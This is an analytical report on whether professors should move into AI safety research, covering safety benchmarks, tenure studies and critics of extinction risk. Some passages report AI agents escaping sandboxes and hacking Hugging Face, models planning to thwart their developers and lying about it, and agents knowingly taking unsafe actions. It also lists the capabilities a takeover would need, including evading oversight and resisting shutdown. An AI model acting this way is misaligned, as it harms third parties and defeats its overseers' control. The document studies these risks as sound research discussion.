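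| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
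| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. The negative values mean that more capable models did worse. The last negative value is unsurprising, because a model too weak to help design a weapon passes without any safety work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point by comparing GPT-2 with GPT-5.

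Whether a model appears to have become better calibrated can depend on the metric. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. A researcher who reported the Brier score could therefore mistake an improvement in accuracy for an improvement in calibration.

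This evidence shows that relabelling is easy, but not that professors do it more than others. Ren and colleagues compared models, not researchers, and a benchmark can measure something important that also improves with scale. They suggest three causes of safetywashing: people assume that whatever a famous safety team does is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. Only the desire for grants is mainly an academic temptation. One of the areas they criticize most, the supervision of AI systems that outperform their human supervisors, was popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but attracted little interest from AI researchers in general.

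Newer studies complicate the result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. One question in a well-known bias test says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or bad reasoning. Accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to agree more than benchmarks on the same subject. Some of the high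 correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore have arisen because both kinds of test were multiple choice.

The link between safety scores and capability looks much weaker for agents, AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured models' knowledge with two exam-style tests. Knowledge correlated 0.60 with success at ordinary retail tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models instead of 21, though the samples are too small to say whether the relationship changed. In the same paper, an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18. The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from only 26 chat models, so they deserve some of the same caution.

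Recent models show the gap too. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews 40 tests of behavior, describes agents that recognize an action as unsafe and take it anyway. Ren and colleagues had found early signs of this in 2024, when models' moral knowledge improved with capability but their conduct didn't. A professor who wants to avoid streetlighting could reasonably start with the behavior that fails to improve as models get better.

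### Theory as a streetlight

Ren and colleagues criticize theorists at least as strongly as researchers who relabel their existing work as safety. They call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning. For most areas, they wrote out plausible arguments for and against working on the area, then showed that such arguments are a poor guide to what the benchmarks measure. For example, much the same arguments apply to older attacks that alter a text and to modern jailbreaks, but more capable models are often better at resisting the older attacks and no better at resisting jailbreaks.

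Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, had already used the joke about the keys against theorists in 2017. Defending machine learning against the charge that it was alchemy, he argued that engineers built steam engines before anyone had thermodynamics, and that sticking to a method because you can prove things about it is like looking for the keys where the light is. Critics of Wentworth make the same argument against agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoning agents, which sometimes assumes unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent's thinking and the world. Defenders answer that every mathematical science uses such idealizations, including machine learning, and that agent foundations researchers have worked harder than most on what happens when that boundary doesn't hold.

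The benchmarks can't settle this dispute, because theorists worry about systems far more capable than any that Ren and colleagues tested, and would hardly expect a multiple-choice test to detect the problem. But the theorists' lack of contact with experiment is a weakness, because people reason badly over long chains of abstract steps when nothing corrects them. Even an organizer of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised, rejected his blanket dismissal of other work and conceded that experimental approaches might succeed where theory fails.

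The two kinds of skeptic would turn away different professors. Wentworth wants physicists and distrusts most of what machine learning researchers do, whereas Ren and colleagues distrust long verbal arguments and want measurements. A funder who accepted both sets of objections would recruit hardly anyone, so it matters which is right.

### What would count against each side

The skeptics' case would be much weaker if senior entrants made progress on a problem that scale doesn't fix. For example, a professor's group might find a way to reduce sycophancy that doesn't change a model's general ability and keeps working on several later generations of models. Yudkowsky's position is harder to test because he doubts that the field could recognize progress. He and Wentworth could help by naming some results in advance that would impress them.

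Supporters would have reason to worry if, five years on, professors' safety papers still used the methods of their earlier careers and reported gains that a larger model would have produced anyway. The first visitors to Tsimerman's institute will be a convenient group to follow. Someone could record which problems they consider most important when they leave and check what they are working on two years later. If most have moved to easier problems, that would suggest Wentworth's selection model applies to professors as well as students.

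The dispute over theory needs a different test. If theorists used a theorem to predict a failure in a large model before any experimenter had seen it, that would be strong evidence that they are working on the right problems. If physicists and mathematicians work apart for years and nobody who builds or tests models uses anything they produce, that would count against both Wentworth's standard for recruits and his advice to keep them separate.

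## The case against redirecting research toward catastrophic risk

LeCun's complaint about theory concerns method, and someone who shares it could still want more professors to work on AI safety. His more basic objection is that the catastrophe is imaginary. Other critics accept that AI might one day do something terrible but would still rather academics worked on other problems. Some worry mainly about what a professor gives up by switching to AI safety, or about who pays for the new work.

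### Whether the danger is too speculative to study

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), who teaches at the University of Tunis, examines three steps in the argument that AI could lead to human extinction. AI first improves itself very quickly, then far exceeds human ability, and finally turns out to have aims that are lethal to us. El Louadi considers the whole argument speculative. But several doubtful steps can still leave a substantial risk. If each of the three had an even chance of holding, the chance of all three would be one in eight, which is within the 10% to 20% that Hinton gives for human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

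LeCun would put the chance of each link far lower. On October 12, 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. The Korean journalist Park Ji-eun reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) that LeCun argued AI improves gradually, in one area after another, so an all-powerful system can't appear suddenly and take charge. LeCun also said that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

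That exception is large, because an agent breaks into a computer network by writing and running software, and researchers build better AI largely with mathematics and software. LeCun added that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. But jets became safe because generations of engineers studied how they fail, so his comparison is close to an argument for safety research, though not for research on extinction.

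Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, holds a similar view. In an interview for the newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. He took Hinton to be arguing that we know how the brain works, that we can reproduce it in silicon, and that many copies that pool what they learn would improve exponentially. He found none of these steps credible. But he made an exception for Bengio, who "does things that directly focus on safety." Jordan therefore objects much more to the predictions about superintelligence than to a professor who does safety research.

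### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, without a person directing the attack. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about such incidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026), he says the agents did exactly what their developers had asked. He says they should have been in sandboxes, closed environments for testing software safely, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed." Jordan also blames bad engineering. He says OpenAI ran rather stupid experiments that let the agents act without restriction and encouraged them to do so. He adds that chemical engineers would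 never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. But they do set off test explosions at remote sites, so his comparison supports testing dangerous agents with better containment.

They may well be right about the cause. If OpenAI encouraged the agents to attack, the incident is better evidence of what agents can do than of what they are inclined to do, and it is little evidence that they want power or survival. But LeCun's account leaves out a problem that alignment researchers study. If the agents did what the developers asked, and the developers also wanted them to stay inside, then the developers asked for something other than what they intended.

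In the spring of 2025, a commenter called JanSteen suggested, under Aaronson's announcement of his alignment group, that alignment would become a problem once AI had a will of its own. Aaronson replied that models in research settings had already made plans to thwart their makers' instructions and lied about it, though without any serious damage that he knew of. JanSteen then proposed sorting such cases by who is to blame. Under JanSteen's scheme, if a person coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to make a neurotoxin, the person is at fault and the problem is one of security, whereas if the chatbot decides to stop answering questions and spend 100,000 years on a mathematical problem, that is a failure of alignment. The Hugging Face attack does not fit neatly into either category, because people set up the test but the agents found their own way to a real company.

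Critics can therefore no longer dismiss the research as speculative on the grounds that there is nothing to study. In 2019 Bengio could reasonably think it premature to design safety mechanisms for machines that nobody knew how to build, but AI agents now exist and have had real victims. Even if the problem is one of engineering, somebody still has to find out how to build a sandbox that contains agents, and whether one can keep containing them as they get better at software.

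The narrower claim that today's systems can't take control from humanity still holds. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, supports this claim, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To take control, a system would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. This is a weaker reason to avoid the research than it sounds, because a research program takes years to build and AI may advance in that time.

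The step from loss of control to extinction also remains speculative. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI companies, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. But he says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill would manage to kill everyone, and he thinks the people who predict it know nothing about how war works. An AI agent's escape from a sandbox would not answer this objection. Still, AI could do enormous damage without killing everyone, and research on keeping agents under control would be useful whether or not extinction is a realistic risk.

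The most durable version of this case may be *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They object when utopians and pessimists treat AI like a separate species that is highly autonomous and may become superintelligent. Someone who agrees with them can see the Hugging Face attack as a serious industrial accident and want professors of computer security to study it. Their view would be harder to reconcile with repeated attacks that nobody had encouraged agents to make, or with an escape from a sandbox that independent security experts had approved. Such an escape would also count against LeCun's claim that these incidents are "totally preventable."

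Such incidents are difficult to extrapolate from in either direction. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AI abilities as profoundly uneven, with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on others that look much the same. An agent that can hack a company may therefore be hopeless at the planning a takeover would need, and a model that fails a child's puzzle may still be dangerous. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. If he is right, good behavior in tests is a poor guide to behavior elsewhere, which is one of the main worries of alignment researchers.

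### Harms happening now

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks talk of extinction conceals what AI companies are doing today. In a podcast interview on November 5, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that reporters ask her how she knows that "magical machine gods don't exist," and she thinks the burden of proof belongs to the people who predict them. A month earlier, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused company leaders of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

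Gebru also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. They could have agreed on the facts and still disagreed, because Musk ranked dangers by whether anyone would survive, while Gebru gave more weight to suffering already under way.

Some academics apply the argument directly to research. After hundreds of experts signed a statement on AI extinction risk in May 2023, Sridhar, who teaches at Bengio's university, warned in Noema magazine that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers from more pressing work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but gives priority to urgent harms because research funding is limited. It also cites evidence that AI progress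 had slowed. That evidence has not held up, but the argument about funding doesn't depend on it.

Mitchell is a less straightforward ally of Gebru than people sometimes assume. She has criticized the alignment community, saying that to many outsiders it "looks something like a religion," with revered leaders and unquestioned doctrine (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). But her 2026 essay is about how unpredictable current systems are, a problem that should worry researchers on both sides.

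Bengio, Aaronson and Tsimerman, the best-known cases, did not give up projects on present harms such as biased lending or data centers' water use. This objection would be strong if professors were leaving such work. AI safety is also still a small part of AI research, so people could move to either subject from many other areas. The objection has more force where attention is scarce. A legislature may pass only one AI bill in a session, and a famous professor who testifies about extinction can crowd out a witness on liability.

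Marcus thinks talk of doom has done harm by making the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever someone says AI will kill us all. LeCun calls the same talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." They can't both be right about its effect on the industry, and it would be hard to find out which of them is, since investors have plenty of other reasons to buy. Both object to public warnings, and a professor could spend ten years researching how to contain AI agents without making any.

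### Leaving the subject one knows

A scientist might also say that she will do the most good in the subject she has already mastered. Few people make this argument publicly, probably because those who believe it carry on with their work. Marcus comes close when he says there is little reason to think that people at AI companies understand how the world works beyond their technical expertise. A number theorist has, if anything, less experience of AI than they do. The basic point is hard to deny, because someone who has spent thirty years learning one field will usually be worse at another.

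Academics usually answer this objection by applying their old subject to AI safety, but theorists who do so invite a different criticism. Mostafa Touny, another of Aaronson's readers, worried that theoretical computer scientists were competing with the success of practitioners and shaping their research to look important. He asked why proofs would do more for AI safety than engineers' work, and he recommended an essay by Oded Goldreich, a theorist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel.

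In *On Intellectual and Instrumental Values in Science*, which does not mention AI, Goldreich (2012) distinguishes intellectual values, such as curiosity and understanding, from instrumental values, such as applicability and measurable achievement. He argues that a science needs both but gives priority to the intellectual ones, because each field exists to study some kind of phenomenon and people must understand something before they can use that understanding.

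He then explains how success can spoil a field. Outsiders notice the success, and prestige within the field begins to bring rewards from outside. Competition for prestige grows, and deans and other outsiders who want to judge it need measures they can compare without understanding the work, such as publication counts. Usefulness is easier to measure this way than insight. Some researchers adapt, lose interest in the original questions and become what Goldreich calls "complying insiders." A few months earlier, Goldreich (2011) had looked for signs of this in his own field in *On the status of intellectual values in TOC*. He analyzed how authors justified their papers at STOC, a leading theory conference, over three decades, and found evidence that they had come to attach less importance to intellectual values in roughly the last decade.

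Aaronson replied to Touny that theorists had created the whole foundation of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth investigating whether they could help with alignment. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer, and that without theory he could offer little except moral philosophy and political advocacy. He thus used the argument for staying in one's subject as a reason to work on alignment as a theorist. He had told another reader that theory would still play a smaller part than experiment. But he also repeated an argument that Sutskever and others made when Aaronson joined OpenAI, that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when safety is the concern.

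The precedent of cryptography shows only that theory can sometimes give rise to a practical field, which is all Aaronson claimed. He also objected to Touny's remark that following mere curiosity isn't always healthy, which he found hard to reconcile with the attitude that produces good science. Goldreich agrees with him here. Touny wanted theorists to justify their topics by results, whereas Goldreich fears that this kind of pressure weakens curiosity. Aaronson had said he would turn to alignment only if a technical problem gripped him, so his motive looks fairly healthy by Goldreich's standard. Goldreich's essay is a better warning to a department that hires in AI safety because the subject is fashionable, or to a theorist who presents a theorem that no longer interests her as alignment work.

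### Who pays for the work

Gebru observes that the billionaires who put money into AI, including Musk and Jaan Tallinn, have also spread the fear of extinction. LeCun says many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push," by which he means effective altruism. He points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Neither critic shows that donors changed what any particular professor studied. But funding is concentrated enough that if Open Philanthropy is wrong about what matters, the mistake could affect Aaronson's group, LawZero and Tsimerman's institute all at once.

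Companies have much more money to give. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026) describes a $125 million semiconductor hub that UCLA's engineering school launched with Meta, Broadcom and three other companies. That is more than twelve times the initial grant for Tsimerman's institute. The student columnist, Amelia Zai, asks UCLA's researchers to weigh the harms of their work for such partners. If money narrows what universities study, this hub narrows it toward better chips, and philanthropic grants for safety may slightly offset this.

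A reader of Aaronson's who signed as amon suggested that technology companies pay into an independent charity, where people laid off by the National Science Foundation would choose the projects. The companies would have no say in the results, and universities could avoid what happened when the tobacco industry paid for research. AI safety donors could use the same arrangement to avoid the charge that one circle of friends sets the agenda.

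### Probabilities and priorities

Critics of redirecting often sound as if they agree with one another, but they dispute different quantities. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent it, *r* the fraction by which a professor's year of work reduces that chance, and *L* the number of lives at stake. The expected benefit of the year is

Lives saved = *p* × *r* × *L*

Suppose *p* is 10%, *r* is one in ten million and *L* is 8 billion. The year would then save 80 lives on average. If the same professor could save 20 lives by making medical software more reliable, she should move to AI safety. If *p* were 0.1%, she would save 0.8 lives and should stay with the software. She should also stay if *p* were 10% but *r* were one in a hundred million, since the year would then save only 8. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *r*.

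LeCun and Jordan mainly dispute *p*, as does the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10% within the next decade. The difference between Hubinger's and Alexander's estimates hardly matters for this calculation, but a skeptic's could be a hundred times lower than either.

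Marcus doubts *p* in the near future and also disputes *r*. He says people who fear doom have raised perhaps a billion dollars, and that none of the safety work they sponsored has produced a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem. Someone who accepts Alexander's probability could still stay out of the field for that reason. The researchers at Brookings allow for extreme risks but put other harms first, so their disagreement is purely about priorities. Gebru rejects both the probability and the priority, and thinks the warnings themselves do damage.

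More escapes from sandboxes might change LeCun's or Jordan's mind. Marcus would want to see a safety method that works. A professor deciding whether to move into AI safety should want that too, because *r* depends partly on whether there is anything useful for her to do.

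## Whether tenure makes researchers willing to change direction

A professor who decides that AI safety deserves her time still has to leave work that is going well for work that may fail. Tenure is supposed to make that easier, and if it does, funders should look first to tenured professors. But some other theories of why universities grant tenure don't predict that professors will change direction.

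### Three theories of tenure

According to the selection theory, the years before tenure are a long test that identifies people who would do good research under almost any conditions, so the university can safely stop checking on them. The incentive theory is that assistant professors work hard because they would otherwise lose their jobs, and ease off once the threat is gone. The search theory, the usual justification for tenure, is that job security lets people attempt things that will probably fail. *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) points out that someone who tries something innovative and fails looks a lot like someone who is shirking, so an employer who punished failure would get very little innovation.

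If selection matters most, professors should stay productive after tenure, probably at whatever they were already good at. If incentives matter most, they should publish less. If the search theory is right, they should take up new topics, write more unusual papers and fail more often. All three theories could be partly true, but only the search theory gives much reason to expect tenured professors to move to AI safety.

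### What 12,611 professors did after tenure

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues tested these predictions on 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines in *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), published in PNAS in 2025. They started from yearly staff lists covering about 300,000 faculty and dated tenure by the change of title from assistant to associate professor. They combined these lists with three publication databases, a dissertation database and personnel records from two large universities. Everyone in the main sample got tenure between 2012 and 2015, so the researchers could compare the five years before tenure with the five years after and stop before the pandemic.

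On average, professors published more every year until the year before tenure, then stayed near that peak. But output fell after tenure in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. In the other ten disciplines, which include computer science, physics and biology, it held steady, and most individuals published more per year after tenure than before. Hardly anyone in any discipline stopped publishing.

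The ten steady disciplines mostly work in laboratories or large groups. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and continuous funding may keep their output high. Theoretical computer scientists, who often work alone or in pairs, may behave more like mathematicians. When the researchers instead divided faculty into 170 subfields by team size, the decline appeared in those where the typical paper has three authors or fewer.

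Age alone is a poor explanation for why professors' output stopped growing at tenure. Tripodi and colleagues grouped professors by how long they had taken to get tenure, and output stopped growing at tenure whether that came six years after the doctorate or fourteen. They found no equally sharp change among people with similar doctorates who had not received tenure by the end of the period, who had moved to Britain, France or Germany, or who worked for American government agencies. This doesn't prove that tenure caused the change, because professors who get tenure are still a selected group.

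### New topics and unusual papers

To study changes of direction, the researchers linked any two of a professor's papers that cited the same work, then used an algorithm to find clusters, which they treated as topics. About two-thirds of professors started at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped one. Almost nobody switched completely. In every discipline, professors published fewer papers on their old topics after tenure, and in the laboratory disciplines papers on new topics made up the difference.

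This resembles Aaronson's partial move, but most of these new topics were probably much smaller changes than his. A number theorist who took up a different family of equations, with a different set of references, could count as having started a new topic. The two-thirds figure also lacks a baseline. Professors start new topics before tenure too, and the comparisons with people outside the tenure system cover how much they published, not how often they changed topic.

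Tripodi and colleagues defined a "hit" as a paper among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year. Both the number of hits and their share of all papers generally fell after tenure. Among professors who had started a new topic, papers on it became hits more often than their later papers on old topics, but less often than their pre-tenure papers on those old topics. This comparison covers only people whose new topic lasted long enough to produce several connected papers, and many of the new topics may have been close to the old ones. It therefore does not necessarily conflict with the pivot penalty, the measured fall in a paper's impact as its topic moves further from its authors' earlier work.

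The researchers also asked whether the work was new to science as a whole. Their measures look for papers that cite unusual combinations of journals. One of them defines the commonness of a pair of journals *i* and *j* as

Commonness of *i* and *j* = (*Nᵢⱼ* × *N*) / (*Nᵢ* × *Nⱼ*)

*N* is the number of journal pairs in the reference lists of all papers in the same subfield and year, *Nᵢ* and *Nⱼ* are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and *Nᵢⱼ* is the number that include both. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, of which 200 include a cryptography journal and 100 include a neuroscience journal. By chance, about two pairs would include both. If only one does, the commonness is 0.5, and citing both journals is unusual. A paper's score is the 10th percentile of its pairs' values, so a few unusual pairs are enough to make it novel.

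Professors' papers became more novel after tenure on both this measure and the main one, which uses a similar idea. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, says professors were "much more likely" to do research that was new to science. That seems too strong. In a regression that compared each professor's papers before and after tenure and allowed for differences between subfields, papers after tenure were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. Allowing for differences between journals instead reduced this to 0.7 points. Novelty also rose gradually, without the sharp break seen in output, so greater experience could explain the rise about as well as job security.

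The evidence that tenure changes how much professors publish is therefore much better than the evidence that it changes what they work on, although the choice of topic matters more for AI safety.

### Economists seem to take fewer risks

Brogaard and colleagues collected the career histories of everyone who had worked in a top-50 American economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014. Their main sample was 980 people who got tenure before 2004, each followed from five years before tenure to ten years after. A paper with two authors counted as half a paper for each.

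Publications fell by about 30% in the first two years after tenure and by another 15% over the next eight. Some of the first drop is to be expected, because departments tend to grant tenure just after a run of success, but the later decline is harder to explain this way. "Home runs", papers in the top 10% by citations for their year, fell by 30% and then another 35% over the same periods, while papers in the bottom 10% became more common. The pattern was similar at the most prestigious departments and for papers that had at least ten years to gather citations. Extra committee work doesn't explain the drop in quality well either, since a busy professor would presumably give up the weakest projects first.

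Brogaard and colleagues concluded that economists take fewer risks after tenure. They reasoned that taking more risks should produce more very successful papers, or hits. That holds only if risky projects are more likely than safe ones to become hits. Suppose 20% of a professor's safe projects become hits and 10% flop. If 30% of risky projects become hits and 40% flop, taking more risks produces more of both. If only 10% of risky projects become hits and 40% flop, taking more risks produces fewer hits and more flops. Brogaard and colleagues found fewer hits and more flops after tenure, which fits the second case, but laziness would also produce this pattern. Tripodi and colleagues found a similar fall in hits and considered it consistent with more risk-taking because novelty had risen.

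What researchers attempt is better evidence of their willingness to change direction than how often they are cited. Brogaard and colleagues checked whether tenured economists were more likely to work with a new coauthor, publish in a new journal or enter a new area, such as labor economics or finance. They controlled for career stage and the number of areas each person had already tried. When they compared the same economists before and after tenure, the chance that a paper was in a new area was 0.9 percentage points higher after tenure, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. The results for new coauthors and journals were just as weak.

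| | Tripodi and colleagues | Brogaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 12,611 people, 15 disciplines | 980 people, economics and finance |
| Year of tenure | 2012–2015 | Before 2004 |
| Years followed after tenure | 5 | 10 |
| Papers counted | Those in broad databases | Those in 51 leading journals |
| Output after tenure | Steady overall, lower in economics | Lower |
| Change of direction | Two-thirds started a new topic | No clear increase in new areas |

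The two studies agree about economists' output. Their disagreement about direction may come mostly from the limits of their data. An economist who started to publish on AI safety at machine learning conferences would no longer appear in the 51 journals and would look like someone who had stopped working. The areas were also broad, so a large change within finance wouldn't be counted. On the other hand, Brogaard and colleagues' test, unlike the two-thirds figure, accounts for how often people branch out anyway. The most likely interpretation of both studies is that professors widen their interests somewhat in mid-career, with or without help from tenure, and rarely leave their field.

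An economist who had just received tenure after publishing 26 articles wrote in Economist Writing Every Day's *Post Tenure Agenda* that he expected tenure to change behavior a lot because it changes incentives so much. He observed that most professors do spend less time on research after tenure, but that it is "surprisingly rare" for economists to change what kind of research they do.

### Tenure and entry into AI safety

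No study has yet measured whether tenure makes academics more likely to enter AI safety. Tripodi and colleagues' main data end in 2020, before most of the growth in safety papers at the leading conferences. Someone could now match those papers to faculty lists and see whether professors' share of safety work rises faster after tenure than it does for untenured researchers of the same age.

The closest evidence concerns seniority rather than tenure itself. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI, then asked the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Those who accepted the arguments tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has written, but willingness to work on alignment did not differ by h-index.

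An h-index is a poor proxy for tenure, and the sample included people in industry. People's answers also didn't reliably predict what they did. Five or six months later, 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work, but none of that group had expressed interest in alignment research when asked. The reasons people gave Gates may be more useful. They wanted to know whether they had the flexibility to take on a project close to their existing interests and skills. Tenure can provide some of that flexibility, but someone still has to find a suitable project.

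### Protection for unpopular opinions

David Krueger, who works on reducing extinction risk from AI, took a tenure-track job at Cambridge in 2021. *AI x-risk reduction* gives his reasons, including that tenure offers much better job security than a technology company and that companies don't support many kinds of outspoken advocacy. He thought that radical regulation was probably necessary and that companies were unlikely to support anything that threatened their main business.

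When Krueger later testified to Canada's Parliament, he said that extinction risk had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. Their fear was understandable, because an assistant professor's tenure depends partly on letters from other academics, most of whom, he told Transformer, had until recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Yet he says he raised the subject at every opportunity for more than a decade. He seems to have done so without tenure, since CIFAR's *David Krueger* page still lists him as an assistant professor, a rank that normally comes before tenure. Although he didn't need that protection, we can't tell from his case how many others kept quiet for lack of it.

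Tenure also can't protect a professor from awkwardness. An academic mathematician who wrote *mathematicians are feeling the doom* in 2026 had, by their own estimate, persuaded about 20 colleagues and students to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. Approaching people they knew less well, or writing publicly for mathematicians, seemed to them to have drawbacks and risks. They sometimes had to be forceful in the private conversations, which probably worked only because of existing trust. The mathematician doesn't mention whether they have tenure, but none of these reasons concern job security.

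As AI safety becomes an ordinary research field, the protection of tenure matters less for most of the work. An assistant professor can now build a tenure case from interpretability papers at leading conferences. Tenure should matter most for the slow, hard problems that Wentworth and Yudkowsky accuse the field of avoiding.

### What tenure leaves exposed

Students' need for papers limits even a tenured professor's freedom. This may partly explain why output stays so high after tenure in laboratory disciplines, and it suggests that a mathematician could use tenure to work on a slow problem more easily than a machine learning professor with eight students could. Tenure also doesn't provide grants or computing power.

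Tenure may not guarantee a full salary. According to *Academic tenure* (2026), a professor's blog post, some universities, particularly medical schools, expect researchers to bring in at least half of their pay from outside grants, and cut the salaries of those who don't. A biologist in that position who wanted to work on AI safety would need a new funder before she could afford to lose the old one.

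Promotion still matters after tenure. Saurabh Bagchi, a computing professor at Purdue, believes tenure lets people take on ambitious projects, but warns that a tenured professor who annoys enough students can still hurt her chances of promotion. Universities can also cut posts when they reorganize. Pearls and Irritations' *Proposed cuts at ACU threaten work on Safe AI* protests against a plan at Australian Catholic University that would have ended the posts of nearly every academic there who worked on ethical AI.

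Some people give up a university job to enter AI safety, so the job's security can't be what made them willing to change direction. Daniel Murfet worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic at the University of Melbourne. According to MATS's page *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organization. For someone like him, a secure post is mainly something to lose, although a university can reduce the loss by granting leave.

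Assistant professors are probably less likely to be denied tenure than many of them imagine, but the consequences are severe. Physics Today's *When tenure fails* describes a biophysicist who still has his rejection letter a decade later. His department had refused only one other person in 25 years. With those odds, an assistant professor might reasonably take up AI safety early. The usual advice would be to wait for tenure, but someone hired in 2026 who did so would start in about 2032. Krueger told Parliament that superintelligent AI is about five years away if nobody intervenes, so anyone who believes him can't wait that long.

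## What a change of direction costs in publications and citations

Anyone who moves into AI safety, with or without tenure, starts writing papers on a subject that other people know better. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents, and found that the further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the less other people cited the result. The study covers almost every field that an established academic might come from, though it isn't about AI safety.

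### How the distance is computed

For each author, Hill and colleagues counted how often the papers of the previous three years had cited each journal. They then compared those counts with the references in the new paper. If *R*ₒ is the list of old counts and *R*ₙ the list of new ones,

Pivot size = 1 − (*R*ₙ · *R*ₒ) / (‖*R*ₙ‖ × ‖*R*ₒ‖)

The top of the fraction is the product of the two counts for each journal, summed over all journals. ‖*R*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

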